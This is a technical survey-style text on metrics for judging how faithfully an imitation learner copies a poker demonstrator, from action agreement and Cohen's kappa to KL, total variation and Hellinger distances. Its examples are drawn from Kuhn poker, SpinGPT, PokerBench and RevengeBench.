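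Sorting information sets into groups discards the differences within each group. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by giving each information set a learned list of numbers. The loss matters when judging a copy because a demonstrator that bets with the better half of a group and a learner that bets with the worse half have the same betting frequency for that group.

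### Distances between whole policies

A distance between hands is only one part of comparing policies. Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016), in *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies*, define a distance between complete policies for a game with a single round of betting. Each player puts in half a dollar and receives one of ten cards. The first player bets any amount from nothing to $3 in steps of ten cents, giving 31 possible bets, and the second player calls or folds. For each card, Ganzfried and Yusuf take the earth mover's distance between the two policies' distributions over the 31 bets and divide it by 30, its largest possible value. They then average the results over the ten cards.

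When cards are hidden, bets of $1.80 and $1.70 can differ in important ways, even though a distance that measures how far money must move between bets, instead of counting mismatches, treats them as nearly the same. When all cards are equally likely, one equilibrium policy for the first player bets $1.80 every time with the highest card, 64.3% of the time with the lowest, and never with any other. Suppose a learner copies this policy perfectly except that it bluffs with $1.70. Its distance from the original is 0.643 × 1/30 × 1/10, or about 0.002. But every $1.70 bet now comes from the lowest card, so an opponent who notices can call it with anything.

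Ganzfried and Yusuf recognize the problem, noting that a player who bets one size with weak hands and another with strong ones is very easy to exploit. They hoped to add exploitability as a further measure, and suggested that a good distance between policies could help poker sites detect players who are really known programs. Their own distance cannot handle several rounds, because it weights every card equally and does not account for how often each situation arises.

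In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) compare action probabilities for every group of hands at each point in the public betting. They multiply each difference by the chance that the player holds that group, given the betting so far. In Kuhn poker, a first player with *a* = 1/3 who has just checked holds a J with probability 2/5 and a Q with probability 3/5, and never a K. The comparison would therefore give zero weight to how a learner responds to a bet after checking with a K.

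They used the distance to guess an opponent's policy by finding the one closest to equilibrium that fitted the observed betting frequencies. They tried absolute differences, squared differences and a simpler procedure that shifts probability between hands in order of strength. Against an opponent who always raised, the simple procedure earned 1.39 small bets per hand, and the other two earned 0.88 and 1.14. Against an opponent who acted at random, it earned 1.77, and the other two earned 2.16 and 2.29. Several policies can be equally close to the equilibrium, as they point out, and the solver returns whichever it finds first, so a small distance does not single out a policy.

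### What the deal and the other players contribute

The chance of reaching a position in a game is the product of three probabilities: that the necessary cards are dealt, that the policy under study takes the actions leading there, and that the other players take theirs. The policy controls only the second of these.

If the first player in Kuhn poker always checks, the player's own factor is 1 at every decision about calling a bet, so only the deal and the opponent determine how often those decisions arise. Comparing just the players' own factors works well when both policies are written down. With only records of play, one has to divide the observed frequencies by the other two factors, which is impossible if the opponent never bets, because the decisions never appear in the records.

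The problem is worse in a cooperative game. In Hanabi, players build stacks of coloured cards from 1 to 5 while seeing everyone's cards except their own, and they can give only a limited number of hints. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes a manoeuvre called the finesse. One player tells a teammate about a 2 that cannot be played yet. A third player sees that the teammate will misread the hint and play the 2 too soon. The third player infers that the hint only makes sense if they hold the matching 1, and plays it first. If the partners do not reason this way, the team can lose a life after the same hint. Two players who give identical hints would therefore produce different sequences of states, depending on their teammates.

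Bard and colleagues say that hidden information "entangles" what a player should do across many situations, because a hint's meaning depends on when else the player would give it. So even a list of visited states is hard to interpret one state at a time.

### A learner that ignores its card

When nothing is hidden, one can learn an opponent's policy by counting how often they take each action at each decision point. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) explains why this fails in poker. When a player folds, the other side's card stays hidden, so an observer doesn't know which count to increase. Likewise, an opponent who raises 30% of the time could be raising with any 30% of the possible hands, and Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) assumed it was the best 30%.

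In Kuhn poker, such a guess can be badly wrong. Suppose the demonstrator plays first and follows the equilibrium strategy with *a* = 1/3, so it opens with a bet one third of the time with a jack, never with a queen, and always with a king. The learner ignores its card and opens with a bet four times in nine, which is also the demonstrator's average rate across the three cards.

| Card | Demonstrator bets | Learner bets | Difference |
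|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1/3 | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| Q | 0 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| K | 1 | 4/9 | 5/9 |
| Average | 4/9 | 4/9 | 10/27 |

Both players open with a bet in 4/9 of hands and a check in 5/9, so the grid distance between them is zero when the record contains only opening actions. The last column gives the total variation distance at each card, which with two actions is the difference in the probability of betting. The average distance is 10/27, or about 0.37. If the record included the cards, the grid distance over pairs of card and opening action would also be 10/27. Comparing states works well in a game this small as long as the states are complete.

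The match fails once more of the hand is visible. Against the equilibrium second player, the learner opens with a bet on a Q and gets called by a K in 2/27 of hands, and both players then show their cards. The demonstrator never shows a Q after an opening bet, so a few dozen hands would probably expose the difference. The public actions also differ. When the demonstrator checks, it cannot be holding the K, so the second player has it more often than usual and bets 3/5 of the time. When the learner checks, the second player bets only 4/9 of the time. All this evidence depends on how the opponent plays, and it would disappear if the second player folded to every bet and ignored its own card when deciding whether to bet after a check.

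Ganzfried proves that an observer's estimate will converge on a player's true policy if different policies always produce different patterns of observations and play keeps returning to every information set. Opening frequencies alone don't meet the first condition, as the learner that ignores its card shows. With showdowns included, Ganzfried's method played 3,000 hands of Kuhn poker against each of 100 randomly generated second players and ended up winning an average of 0.573 chips per hand, close to the 0.576 it would have won with full knowledge of their policies. But Kuhn poker has only six probabilities per player to estimate, and some errors in them don't reduce the exploiting player's winnings. In hold'em, the second condition can't be met with any realistic number of hands.

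## Counting how often the learner picks the same action

A poker record gives the situation a player faced and what the player did. Even if nothing else in the records resembles that situation, one can put the learner in the same spot and see whether it would have done the same. *Action agreement* is the share of test decisions at which it does:

agreement = (test decisions where the learner's action equals the demonstrator's) / (all test decisions).

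Counting matching actions requires no measure of distance between hands, and each recorded decision gives one comparison, however few information sets the records cover. Researchers usually test the learner on decisions it did not train on, because a large network can memorise its training records. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) holds back all records of some players for one test and a period of time for another. The two policies it compares matched 45.0% and 52.1% of the held-back players' actions, and 51.8% and 57.6% of the actions in the held-back period. The gap between the policies on new players is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2 to 12 percentage points. The interval treats each hand as one unit because decisions within a hand are not independent.

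A policy gives probabilities, so the evaluator must decide which single action counts as the learner's answer. The evaluator can draw an action at random from the policy or take its most probable action, and this choice changes the score whenever the policy randomises. Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) set their models to give nearly the same answer every time in *PokerBench*, a test of how well language models play no-limit hold'em.

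### Agreement with the IRC players

Silue and colleagues call this measure "state-level action alignment" and count it over the states visited. On the simpler control tasks, they could track the reward a learner earned as it trained. For poker they had a fixed set of records, so they tracked alignment instead. They averaged ten training runs each of plain adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and of their own version with the cloning term and noise. With their version, alignment rose faster, ended higher and varied less between runs.

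Alignment in poker was modest. Silue and colleagues plot the results on an axis that runs from 30% to 60%, so even the better method ended at about 60% or below. Their records contain no folds, which leaves two choices at almost every decision: check or bet when there is nothing to call, and call or raise when there is. A learner that knew the rules and chose between the two at random would agree about half the time. The improvement over the plain method is also less surprising because the cloning term trains the policy on recorded actions, and alignment counts how often the policy matches them.

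The matches in the same study do not validate these scores, because the learners whose alignment Silue and colleagues had measured did not play in them. The players were new programs trained on the inferred rewards with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action. Their opponent was the default DQN from RLCard, an open-source library of card games. Over a million tournaments with 20 random seeds, they won 96 thousandths of a big blind per hand with the improved reward (standard error 14) and lost 693 with the plain one (standard error 34). Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin, so the improved reward function is clearly more useful.

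Silue and colleagues note, however, that the amount of cloning that gives the best policy may not give the best reward for training another program. In MountainCar, a small amount of cloning helped, but training on the cloning term alone left the discriminator with nothing useful to learn. Testing whether alignment predicts anything about play would require matches between the aligned learners.

### When the demonstrator randomises

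When the Kuhn poker demonstrator with *a* = 1/3 holds a J, it opens with a bet with probability 1/3 and checks otherwise. A perfect copy uses the same probabilities but randomizes independently. Both bet with probability 1/9 and both check with probability 4/9, so they agree 5/9 of the time. A learner that always checks a J agrees more often, 2/3 of the time, because it matches every check the demonstrator makes.

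If the demonstrator takes action *A* with probability p(*A*) and the learner with probability q(*A*), expected agreement is

Σ p(*A*) q(*A*), summed over the actions.

Agreement is highest when the learner always picks the demonstrator's most frequent action, so a learner imitating a poker player scores best by never randomising. It can therefore raise its alignment score by dropping the expert's "probabilistic decision-making tendencies", although Silue and colleagues suggest that alignment shows how well a model mimics them.

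The player who never bluffs still scores higher than the perfect copy when all three cards are counted. Both learners always match the demonstrator's opening with a Q or a K, so the perfect copy agrees 23/27 of the time (85%) and the player who never bluffs agrees 24/27 of the time (89%). Yet a best-responding opponent wins twice as much from the player who never bluffs as from the perfect copy. Scoring each learner's most probable action instead of a random draw gives both 24/27, which removes the worse copy's advantage but doesn't distinguish the two.

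In real poker, too, policies can share a top action but differ in their probabilities. In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the probabilities chosen by a solver, a program that computes approximate equilibrium play. In one hand, a player holding T♦9♣ faces a raise after a flop of 8♠6♥5♦, and the solver calls 63% of the time and raises 37%. A learner that always called would have the right top action. In cases where three of the prompts they tested all led to the right top action, the best prompt's predictions were still 38.8% closer to the solver's probabilities than the next best prompt's. In *RSD-Poker* (2026), three policies tie on action accuracy over 256 recorded decisions, although some assign probabilities that fit the records better than others.

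Randomising also limits how often a learner can agree with the demonstrator. On average, the agreement rate can't exceed the probability of the demonstrator's most likely action, which is 24/27 for the opening decision in Kuhn poker. The limit is lower still for records that pool many players, like the IRC database, because different people play the same hand differently. An alignment of 60% could therefore be poor or close to the best possible. Before the flop, each situation recurs often enough to estimate the limit from the records. If players raise a certain hand 70% of the time, a learner can expect to match them at most 70% of the time. Estimating the limit this way won't work after the flop, for the same reasons the grid failed.

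Zhuang and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing hands for which the solver takes one action more than half the time. But if the solver takes that action only 51% of the time, a learner that always takes it still gets a perfect score.

Another remedy is *top-k accuracy*, which counts a match if the demonstrator's action is among the learner's *k* most probable ones. It does not penalise a learner for ranking two reasonable actions in the wrong order. With *k* = 2, however, every learner scores 100% on the opening decision in Kuhn poker, which has only two actions. Limit hold'em never offers more than three. Top-*k* accuracy makes more sense in bridge bidding, which has 38 possible calls.

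### Folds that never reach the records

Suppose a player makes 1,000 decisions, and the log omits 400 of them because they are folds where the cards weren't seen. One learner trains on the other 600, never folds, and matches 95% of the decisions in a similar log. It would agree with the player on 570 of all 1,000 decisions, or 57%. A second learner folds in exactly the right 400 places and matches 90% of the other decisions, so it scores 90% on the log and 94% overall. Choosing by log score would favor the first learner, even though the second matches the player more often.

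Missing folds also distort the frequencies of the remaining actions. If the player folds some hand 60% of the time, calls 30% and raises 10%, the log will contain 75% calls and 25% raises for that hand. A learner that reproduces the log perfectly will raise this hand two and a half times as often as the player does. Missing folds can also distort the data from earlier rounds. A player who calls on the flop and folds on the turn never shows the cards they called with, so the flop calls with known cards come disproportionately from hands that later improved.

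Unlike more hands from the same kind of log, a player's own records will fix these problems, because they include the cards the player folded. *SpinGPT* (Maugin and Cazenave, 2025) used such records to train a language model for Spin & Go, a fast online tournament with three players. The model trained on 320,000 decisions from 8,800 games that Maugin played professionally between 2018 and 2020. About 27% of the decisions in the test set are folds.

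### When most decisions are easy

In poker, players should fold a 7 and a 2 of different suits in almost any seat, so copying that decision takes little skill. Suppose 90 of 100 test decisions are routine and 10 are hard. One learner matches the demonstrator on 97% of the routine decisions and 20% of the hard ones, for an overall agreement of 89.3%. Another matches 88% of both, for an overall agreement of 88%. The first looks slightly better, although it fails to match the demonstrator on four out of five hard decisions.

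The proportions of actions in real poker can be just as lopsided. Zhuang and colleagues found that a player who always folded would score close to 90% on their test if the test kept the natural mix of decisions. They removed most of the folds so that fold, call, check, and "bet or raise" are each the right answer equally often.

Even on the balanced test, a player could score 50% by checking whenever checking is free and folding otherwise, because this would get every check and every fold right. Of the five models that Zhuang and colleagues tested without further training, only GPT-4 beat that, with 65.5%. The other four scored between 39.7% and 49.8%.

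Overall scores can also hide complete failure on one kind of action. In SafeAdapt-Poker, a simple reference policy matched 50.4% of a set of recorded actions but none of the raises, which the study sorts by size.

The simplest repair is to report the score separately for each kind of decision. Maugin and Cazenave give a full table of what the professional did against what their imitation model chose, from which these figures follow:

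| What the professional did | Test decisions | Model chose the same kind of action |
|---|---|---|
| Fold | 8,668 | 93.9% |
| Check | 7,888 | 88.9% |
| Call | 6,478 | 85.8% |
| Raise | 5,936 | 83.0% |
| Bet | 3,564 | 74.6% |

The model chose the same kind of action as the professional in 87% of all cases, but it checked in a quarter of the cases where the professional bet. The professional may have randomised most in those cases, which would make some of the mismatches unavoidable, but the table doesn't show whether this happened.

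Splitting the results by the demonstrator's action can also mislead, since a learner that bet at every opportunity would score 100% in the last row. The *F₁ score* avoids this by taking the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of the demonstrator's bets that the learner matched and the share of the learner's bets that the demonstrator also made. It is low if either share is low. For bets, the two shares are 74.6% and 77.3%, and F₁ is about 76%. Maugin and Cazenave report an average F₁ of 86% over all kinds of action, giving each kind equal weight regardless of how often it occurs.

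Splitting the score by stage of the hand can be just as informative. Gemma-2B, a small model that Zhuang and colleagues trained, scored 62.7% overall, but 73.1% before the flop and 52.9% after it. The pre-flop score is well above the 50% available from checking and folding, while the post-flop score is only slightly above it.

### Correcting for chance

Instead of comparing a score with a baseline by eye, one can build the baseline into the score. The standard formula is *Cohen's kappa*,

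κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp),

where p_obs is the observed agreement and p_exp is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. To get p_exp, one takes how often each player uses each action overall and works out how often they would coincide if their choices were unrelated. A learner that folds everything gets a κ of exactly 0, even on a test where 90% of the right answers are folds.

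The table below shows this measure for the opening decision in Kuhn poker. It includes the learner from the previous section that ignores its card and bets four times in nine.

| Learner | Agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 85% | 51% | 0.70 |
| Never bluffs with a J | 89% | 52% | 0.77 |
| Ignores its card | 51% | 51% | 0 |

Kappa is low for the learner that ignores its card, which matches the demonstrator only in how often it bets. But kappa does not fix the problem with randomising. The player who never bluffs still scores higher than the perfect copy, and if the test contained only Js, both would score 0.

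The score also depends on what counts as chance. Calculated from Maugin and Cazenave's table, p_exp is 22%, which makes κ 0.83. But that 22% assumes a player who sometimes calls when there is no bet to call. A player who checks when possible and folds otherwise would match 51% of the professional's decisions. Using 51% instead of p_exp in the same formula gives 0.73.

Two players can also agree because both are skilled, even if neither copied the other. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how computer vision models differ from people, calculates that two observers who are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, will be right or wrong together 90.5% of the time. Likewise, two strong poker players who have never met will agree on most hands, because most hands have one good play. If the demonstrator is strong, high agreement may show only that the learner is strong too.

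One way to separate the two is to apply kappa to errors, which measures whether the learner errs on the same decisions as the demonstrator. Researchers who compare image classifiers call this *error consistency*. It is attractive for judging a copy because a player's characteristic mistakes identify them better than their sound plays do. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that error consistency cannot be high when one party is much more accurate than the other. If a solver rates 80% of the demonstrator's decisions and 95% of the learner's as correct, the two can be right or wrong together at most 85% of the time. Chance would give 77%, so κ cannot exceed 0.35. If the demonstrator never errs, κ is 0 or undefined whatever the learner does.

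*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends the measure to use models' probabilities instead of single answers. All these versions still need a correct answer for each decision. In poker, that answer has to come from a solver, and it is often a mixture of actions.

### Near misses, and SpinGPT's all-in bets

In no-limit poker, players also choose how much to bet. If the demonstrator bets 1.6 big blinds and the learner bets 1.5, exact agreement counts this as a miss, just as it would a fold. Maugin and Cazenave therefore also report a *tolerant accuracy*, which accepts any bet or raise within half a big blind of the true size. They tested one version of their model trained only to imitate the professional, and another that, after the same imitation training, was trained on 270,000 solver-generated hands mixed with 50,000 of the original human hands.

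| Model | Compared with | Exact | Tolerant | Average error in bet size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | The professional | 80% | 84% | 0.61 big blinds |
| After solver training | The professional | 79% | 83% | 0.30 big blinds |
| After solver training | The solver | 72% | 78% | 0.93 big blinds |

A fixed tolerance allows a larger relative error on small bets than on large ones. It treats a bet of 1.5 as the same as a bet of 1, but counts 20.6 as a miss for 20. The last column avoids this by reporting the average error in bet size. Solver training halved that error but slightly lowered agreement with the professional, so which version is the closer copy depends on the measure.

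Maugin and Cazenave say that 100% agreement is impossible in principle, since an expert mixes actions, adapts to opponents and makes mistakes. Adapting to opponents limits agreement because the model's input includes the cards, stacks and betting in the current hand, but not whether the professional considered the opponent an amateur.

The version that agreed slightly less with the professional played better, beating the imitation model by 13.2 ± 7.2 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands. That is a reason to prefer it as a poker program, but it doesn't make it a better copy of Maugin.

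The imitation model lost heavily to Slumbot, a program that won the 2018 Annual Computer Poker Competition, and this weakness was not apparent from its agreement scores. Slumbot plays with 200 big blinds on each side. In a Spin & Go, each player starts with 25 and the blinds only go up, so the professional's records contain no position with more than 75 big blinds on the whole table. Betting everything is often right with 25 big blinds or fewer, but the model kept doing it with 200, where it was ruinous.

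Maugin and Cazenave then replaced every all-in bet with a smaller one: two thirds of the pot if the model was first to bet, and three times the opponent's bet otherwise. With this patch, the model won 13.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 30,000 hands, with a margin of error of 12.9. This result applies only to the patched program. The 80% agreement described the model well at the stack sizes in the test set, but it didn't measure agreement at the stack sizes the model played next.

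Zhuang and colleagues found a similar gap. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B, on solver decisions and saved snapshots at three points in training. When the snapshots played each other in matches of 50,000 hands, the one with higher agreement always won. But the best snapshot, which had 80.6% agreement, lost to GPT-4, which had 65.5%, by 22.2 big blinds per 100 hands. That match lasted only 1,000 hands, so the margin is unreliable, but there is a possible cause in the logs. GPT-4 sometimes bet into the player who had raised before the flop. Solvers seldom do this, so the trained model had rarely seen such a bet, and GPT-4 won all 15 hands in which it made one. Agreement tracked strength among snapshots from one training run, which had broadly the same weaknesses, but was less reliable for comparing systems with different weaknesses.

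### Scoring how different two actions are

A *graded action distance* scores how much two actions differ, from 0 (the same) to 1 (as different as possible), whereas a tolerance still divides actions into matches and misses. The scores are then averaged over the test decisions. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) uses one such distance for each of five games. Its demonstrators are 75 programs that language models had written for tournaments, 15 per game. The learners are language models that watch a hidden program play, can write opponents designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and then write a program that should act the same way.

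In poker, folding is at distance 1 from everything else. Checking and calling both count as a raise of zero, since only one of them is ever legal at a time. Any other raise gets a commitment score between 0 and 1,

c = log(1 + *r*) / log(1 + *S*),

where *r* is the raise and *S* is the player's stack, both in chips. The distance between two actions that are not folds is the difference between their scores. With a stack of 1,000 chips, some distances are:

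| One action | Other action | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Raise 100 | Raise 90 | 0.02 |
| Raise 500 | Raise 550 | 0.01 |
| Raise 10 | Raise 50 | 0.22 |
| Call | Raise 20 | 0.44 |
| Call | Raise all 1,000 | 1 |
| Call | Fold | 1 |

The logarithm gives more weight to differences between small raises, and keeps even a small raise well away from a call. Both choices reflect how players think about bets, but the scale is still somewhat arbitrary. If a big blind is 10 chips and bets are measured in big blinds instead of chips, the raise of 20 becomes a raise of 2 from a stack of 100, and its distance from a call drops from 0.44 to 0.24.

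A graded distance can also reward a compromise that the demonstrator would never make. Suppose a player with a certain hand calls half the time and goes all-in half the time. A perfect copy that makes its own random choices is at distance 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so it averages 0.5. A learner that always makes a middling raise of any size also averages 0.5, because its distances from the two actions add up to 1. Rahmani and colleagues avoid this problem because their hidden programs do not randomise, so a perfect copy would score 0, but human poker players do randomise.

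The test positions come from the hidden program's own games, so a learner can't improve its score by steering towards situations where the right action is obvious. Rahmani and colleagues also hid only the 15 highest-rated programs in each game, because a weak program, such as a poker program that always folds before the flop, could be trivial to copy.

For a baseline, they drew five other programs at random from the pool and kept the one closest to the target. In poker this gave an average distance of 0.24 without any learning. This is a better baseline than random play because the pool programs can also play poker. GPT-5 and DeepSeek v4 Pro reached 0.05, and GPT-5.5 reached between 0.02 and 0.03 depending on its settings. These figures make the learners look slightly better than they are, since each had five rounds of revision and was scored on its best round. Across all five games, the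 final copy was worse than an earlier one for between 16% and 55% of the targets, depending on the model.

Poker gave the most consistent results of the five games. When Gemma 4 31B, another language model, repeated the whole task five times, mostly the same programs were hard for it to copy each time. In three of the other games, results varied about as much between repeated runs as between target programs.

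An average of 0.05 can describe very different copies. One learner might fold wrongly at one decision in twenty and be perfect otherwise. Another might raise about 70 chips every time the original raises 100. Even small differences in bet size can matter a great deal if they depend on the cards, as with the learner in the previous section whose bluffs were ten cents smaller than its other bets. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in action can have large effects later, and that rare situations may matter more than their share of the average suggests.

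They also tested whether the recovered programs were useful in practice. Five language models each wrote programs to beat a target under three conditions: knowing only the rules of the game, seeing the recovered copy, or seeing the target's real code. All five won more often with the copy than without it, and more often still with the real code. The models that did worst without help gained the most. These matches covered the other four games but not poker, and the targets in each game were the five that the learners had copied best. It is therefore still unknown how small the distance must be for a copied poker program to help anyone beat the original.

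## Distances between action probabilities

In Kuhn poker, a learner that never bluffs with a jack scores higher on action agreement than a perfect copy of the demonstrator, because the copy makes its random choices independently of the demonstrator's. Comparing action probabilities avoids this problem. If both policies open with a bet one-third of the time when holding a jack, the distance between them for that decision is zero, even if the two players act differently in a particular hand.

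### Distances at one information set

Let p(*A*) and q(*A*) again be the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learner give to action *A*, now at a single information set. The *total variation* distance is the grid distance with actions in place of cells:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(*A*) − q(*A*)|.

With a J, the demonstrator with *a* = 1/3 bets one time in three, and the learner that never bluffs always checks. The total variation distance (TV) between their action probabilities is ½ (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/3. An observer who sees one action, and initially thinks either player equally likely, can name the right player at most (1 + TV)/2 of the time, which here is two times in three.

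The KL divergence, Σ p(*A*) log (p(*A*) / q(*A*)), uses ratios of probabilities instead of differences. From demonstrator to learner it is infinite, because the demonstrator bets with probability 1/3 and the learner never bets. From learner to demonstrator only the check contributes, because the learner always checks, and KL(q, p) = ln (1 / (2/3)) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A single bluff proves that the learner was not playing, whereas a check multiplies the odds that the player was the learner rather than the demonstrator by only 1.5.

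The Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m) with m = (p + q)/2, is about 0.13 for these two policies. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) extends it to any number of policies by comparing each with their average, and uses it to keep a group of cooperating programs varied.

The squared *Hellinger distance* compares square roots of probabilities:

H²(p, q) = Σ (√p(*A*) − √q(*A*))².

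In this form it ranges from 0 to 2. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) uses a version that never exceeds 1, so published values can differ by a constant factor, as published exploitabilities can.

The table gives all five numbers for four learners that hold a J, against the demonstrator who bets it a third of the time.

| Learner bets a J | TV | KL(demonstrator, learner) | KL(learner, demonstrator) | Jensen–Shannon | Squared Hellinger |
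|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.33 | infinite | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 1% of the time | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Half the time | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Always | 0.67 | infinite | 1.10 | 0.32 | 0.85 |

The first two learners play almost identically, but KL(demonstrator, learner) is infinite for the first and 0.91 for the second. This direction, often called forward KL, penalises a learner for omitting actions the demonstrator takes. Reverse KL, KL(learner, demonstrator), penalises it for adding actions the demonstrator doesn't take. If a learner opens with a bet on one Q in a hundred and the demonstrator never does, reverse KL at that information set is infinite, while forward KL is only 0.01.

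None of these distances takes account of how similar two actions are. In Ganzfried and Yusuf's betting game, the learner that bluffed with $1.70 instead of $1.80 revealed every bluff by its bet size, yet its earth mover's distance from the original was only 0.002. Its total variation distance, averaged over the ten cards, is 0.064. A learner that also bets $1.70 with its strong hands gives an opponent almost nothing to exploit, but its average total variation distance is 0.164. Total variation distance registers the change in bet size but is smaller for the more exploitable learner.

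### From one decision to a whole game

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds a J and bets, and the second player holds a K and calls. If the demonstrator plays first, this hand has probability 1/6 × 1/3 × 1, where the factors are the probabilities of the deal, the bluff and the call. If a learner that bluffs half the time plays first, the probability is 1/6 × 1/2 × 1. The ratio of the two is (1/3)/(1/2), because the factors for the deal and the call cancel.

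The same cancellation happens in any game. The probability of a whole game *g*, like that of reaching a position, is the product of chance's factor C(*g*), the other players' factor O(*g*) and the player's own action probabilities:

P(*g*) = C(*g*) · O(*g*) · π(*A*₁ | *I*₁) · π(*A*₂ | *I*₂) · …,

where the player follows policy π and takes action *A*₁ at information set *I*₁, *A*₂ at *I*₂ and so on. C(*g*) and O(*g*) can both depend on cards that the player never sees. But if the opponents keep to the same policies, the factors are the same whether the demonstrator or the learner is in the seat, so they cancel in the ratio. Taking the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum, and averaging over the demonstrator's games gives

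KL(demonstrator's games, learner's games) = Σ r(*I*) · KL(p, q at *I*),

summed over the player's information sets, where r(*I*) is the reach probability when the demonstrator plays. For the reverse divergence, the reach probabilities come from the learner's games. This *chain rule* makes a trajectory divergence practical in games with hidden information. Nobody needs to model the hidden cards or the opponents' policies, because a sample of played games already contains each decision about as often as it arises.

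The three learners from the first table in the Kuhn poker example can be compared over whole hands. The demonstrator again plays first with *a* = 1/3, against a second player who uses the equilibrium strategy.

| Learner | TV over whole hands | KL(learner, demonstrator) | Extra loss to a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policy with *a* = 0 | 0.52 | infinite | 0 |
| Copy that never bluffs with a J | 0.11 | 0.14 | 1/18 |
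| Copy that never calls with a Q | 0.15 | 0.24 | 4/18 |

For the learner that never bluffs, the reverse divergence is the chance of holding a J times the local divergence, or 1/3 × ln 1.5. For the learner that never calls with a Q, it is 2/9 × ln 3, because that learner faces the decision in 2/9 of hands. The forward divergence is infinite for all three policies. The policy in the first row is by far the most distant from the demonstrator on both measures shown, and the only one that gives up nothing against a best response.

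The reach probabilities depend on the opponents. Against a second player who never bets, the learner that never calls with a Q has distance zero, because it never faces a bet to call. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a fixed opponent. It multiplies the product of the player's own action probabilities by the product of the opponent's. The distance is then the average local KL over games that one of the two policies plays against that opponent. The opponent has to give every action some probability, or the comparison will leave out parts of the game.

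Yao and colleagues wanted policies that differed from those they already had, to help find equilibria. In Leduc poker, a small six-card game, adding this distance to the training objective produced less exploitable collections of policies than earlier methods did. The distance therefore captures differences that affect play, though the experiment did not involve imitating a demonstrator.

### Small differences add up

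The professional whom Maugin and Cazenave copied made about 36 decisions per tournament. Suppose a learner differs from its demonstrator by 0.01 nats at each of 40 decisions. By the chain rule, the divergence over the whole tournament is 0.4 nats. *Pinsker's inequality* turns this into a bound on total variation:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2) = √0.2 ≈ 0.45.

An observer who sees a whole tournament could therefore tell the two players apart at most 72% of the time.

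If the demonstrator bets a third of the time at some decision, a learner that bets about 40% of the time differs from it by about 0.01 nats. The total variation distance is only 0.067, so an observer who sees one action could correctly guess which of the two policies produced it at most 53% of the time. If all 40 decisions are like this one, adding up their total variation distances also gives a valid bound, but the sum is 2.7 and total variation can never exceed 1. If the decisions are also independent, the exact distance is about 0.34.

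Pinsker's inequality is less useful when the difference lies in a few rare actions. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which compares versions of a language model, keeps both kinds of bound for this reason. In an extreme case, the learner that never bluffs with a J has infinite forward KL over a hand, so Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound, although the total variation distance is only 1/9.

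Total variation, Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger distance all have an upper bound, and almost any two different policies approach it over enough decisions. A value of 0.34 therefore means little unless the evaluator states whether a "game" is a hand, a tournament or a month of play. KL divergence has no upper bound and grows in proportion to the number of tournaments.

Only KL has an exact chain rule. For squared Hellinger distance, Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) quote a looser relation in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*. The sum of the local distances, averaged over the demonstrator's games, lies between one seventh of the whole-game distance and *T* times that distance, where *T* is the number of decisions. In the 40-decision example, the local values sum to 0.19 and the whole-game value is 0.18, but in other games the two can be far apart.

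Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, generalise the Jensen–Shannon divergence to whole games and apply it to Hanabi. The factors for the deal and the partners cancel here too, because they are the same in both policies' probabilities and in the average. Lupu and colleagues also wanted variety, so they trained a group of dissimilar players and then one program to play well with all of them. This improved the program's scores with unfamiliar partners.

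A trajectory divergence counts every difference in behaviour, including ones that don't matter. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) makes this objection using the example of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which players can walk to the same counter by many routes. Different routes produce different trajectories even when the division of work is identical. Likewise, a Hanabi player with two useless cards can discard either. If the demonstrator always discards the left one and the learner always discards the right one, the KL divergence is infinite in both directions.

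### Log loss and the demonstrator's randomness

All of these formulas need the demonstrator's probabilities, and records contain only actions. The usual substitute is the *log loss*, the average of −log q(*A*) over the actions *A* that the demonstrator took. It needs only the learner's probabilities, and behaviour cloning normally trains by minimising it. As Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, write out, minimising log loss is the same as minimising forward KL, because on average

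log loss = KL(demonstrator, learner) + the demonstrator's entropy.

*Entropy* is the average of −log p(*A*) under the demonstrator's own policy, and it measures how much the demonstrator randomises. When the demonstrator holds a J, the entropy is ⅓ ln 3 + ⅔ ln 1.5, or 0.64. A perfect copy therefore has a log loss of 0.64 on these decisions, and a learner that bets half the time has 0.69.

The demonstrator's entropy doesn't depend on the learner, so if two learners face the same test decisions, the difference between their log losses estimates the difference between their KL divergences. Log loss can therefore rank copies, and unlike action agreement, it gives the true probabilities the best score on average. But it cannot show how close the best copy is to the demonstrator, because a log loss of 0.69 could come from a good copy of a player who randomises or a poor copy of one who never does.

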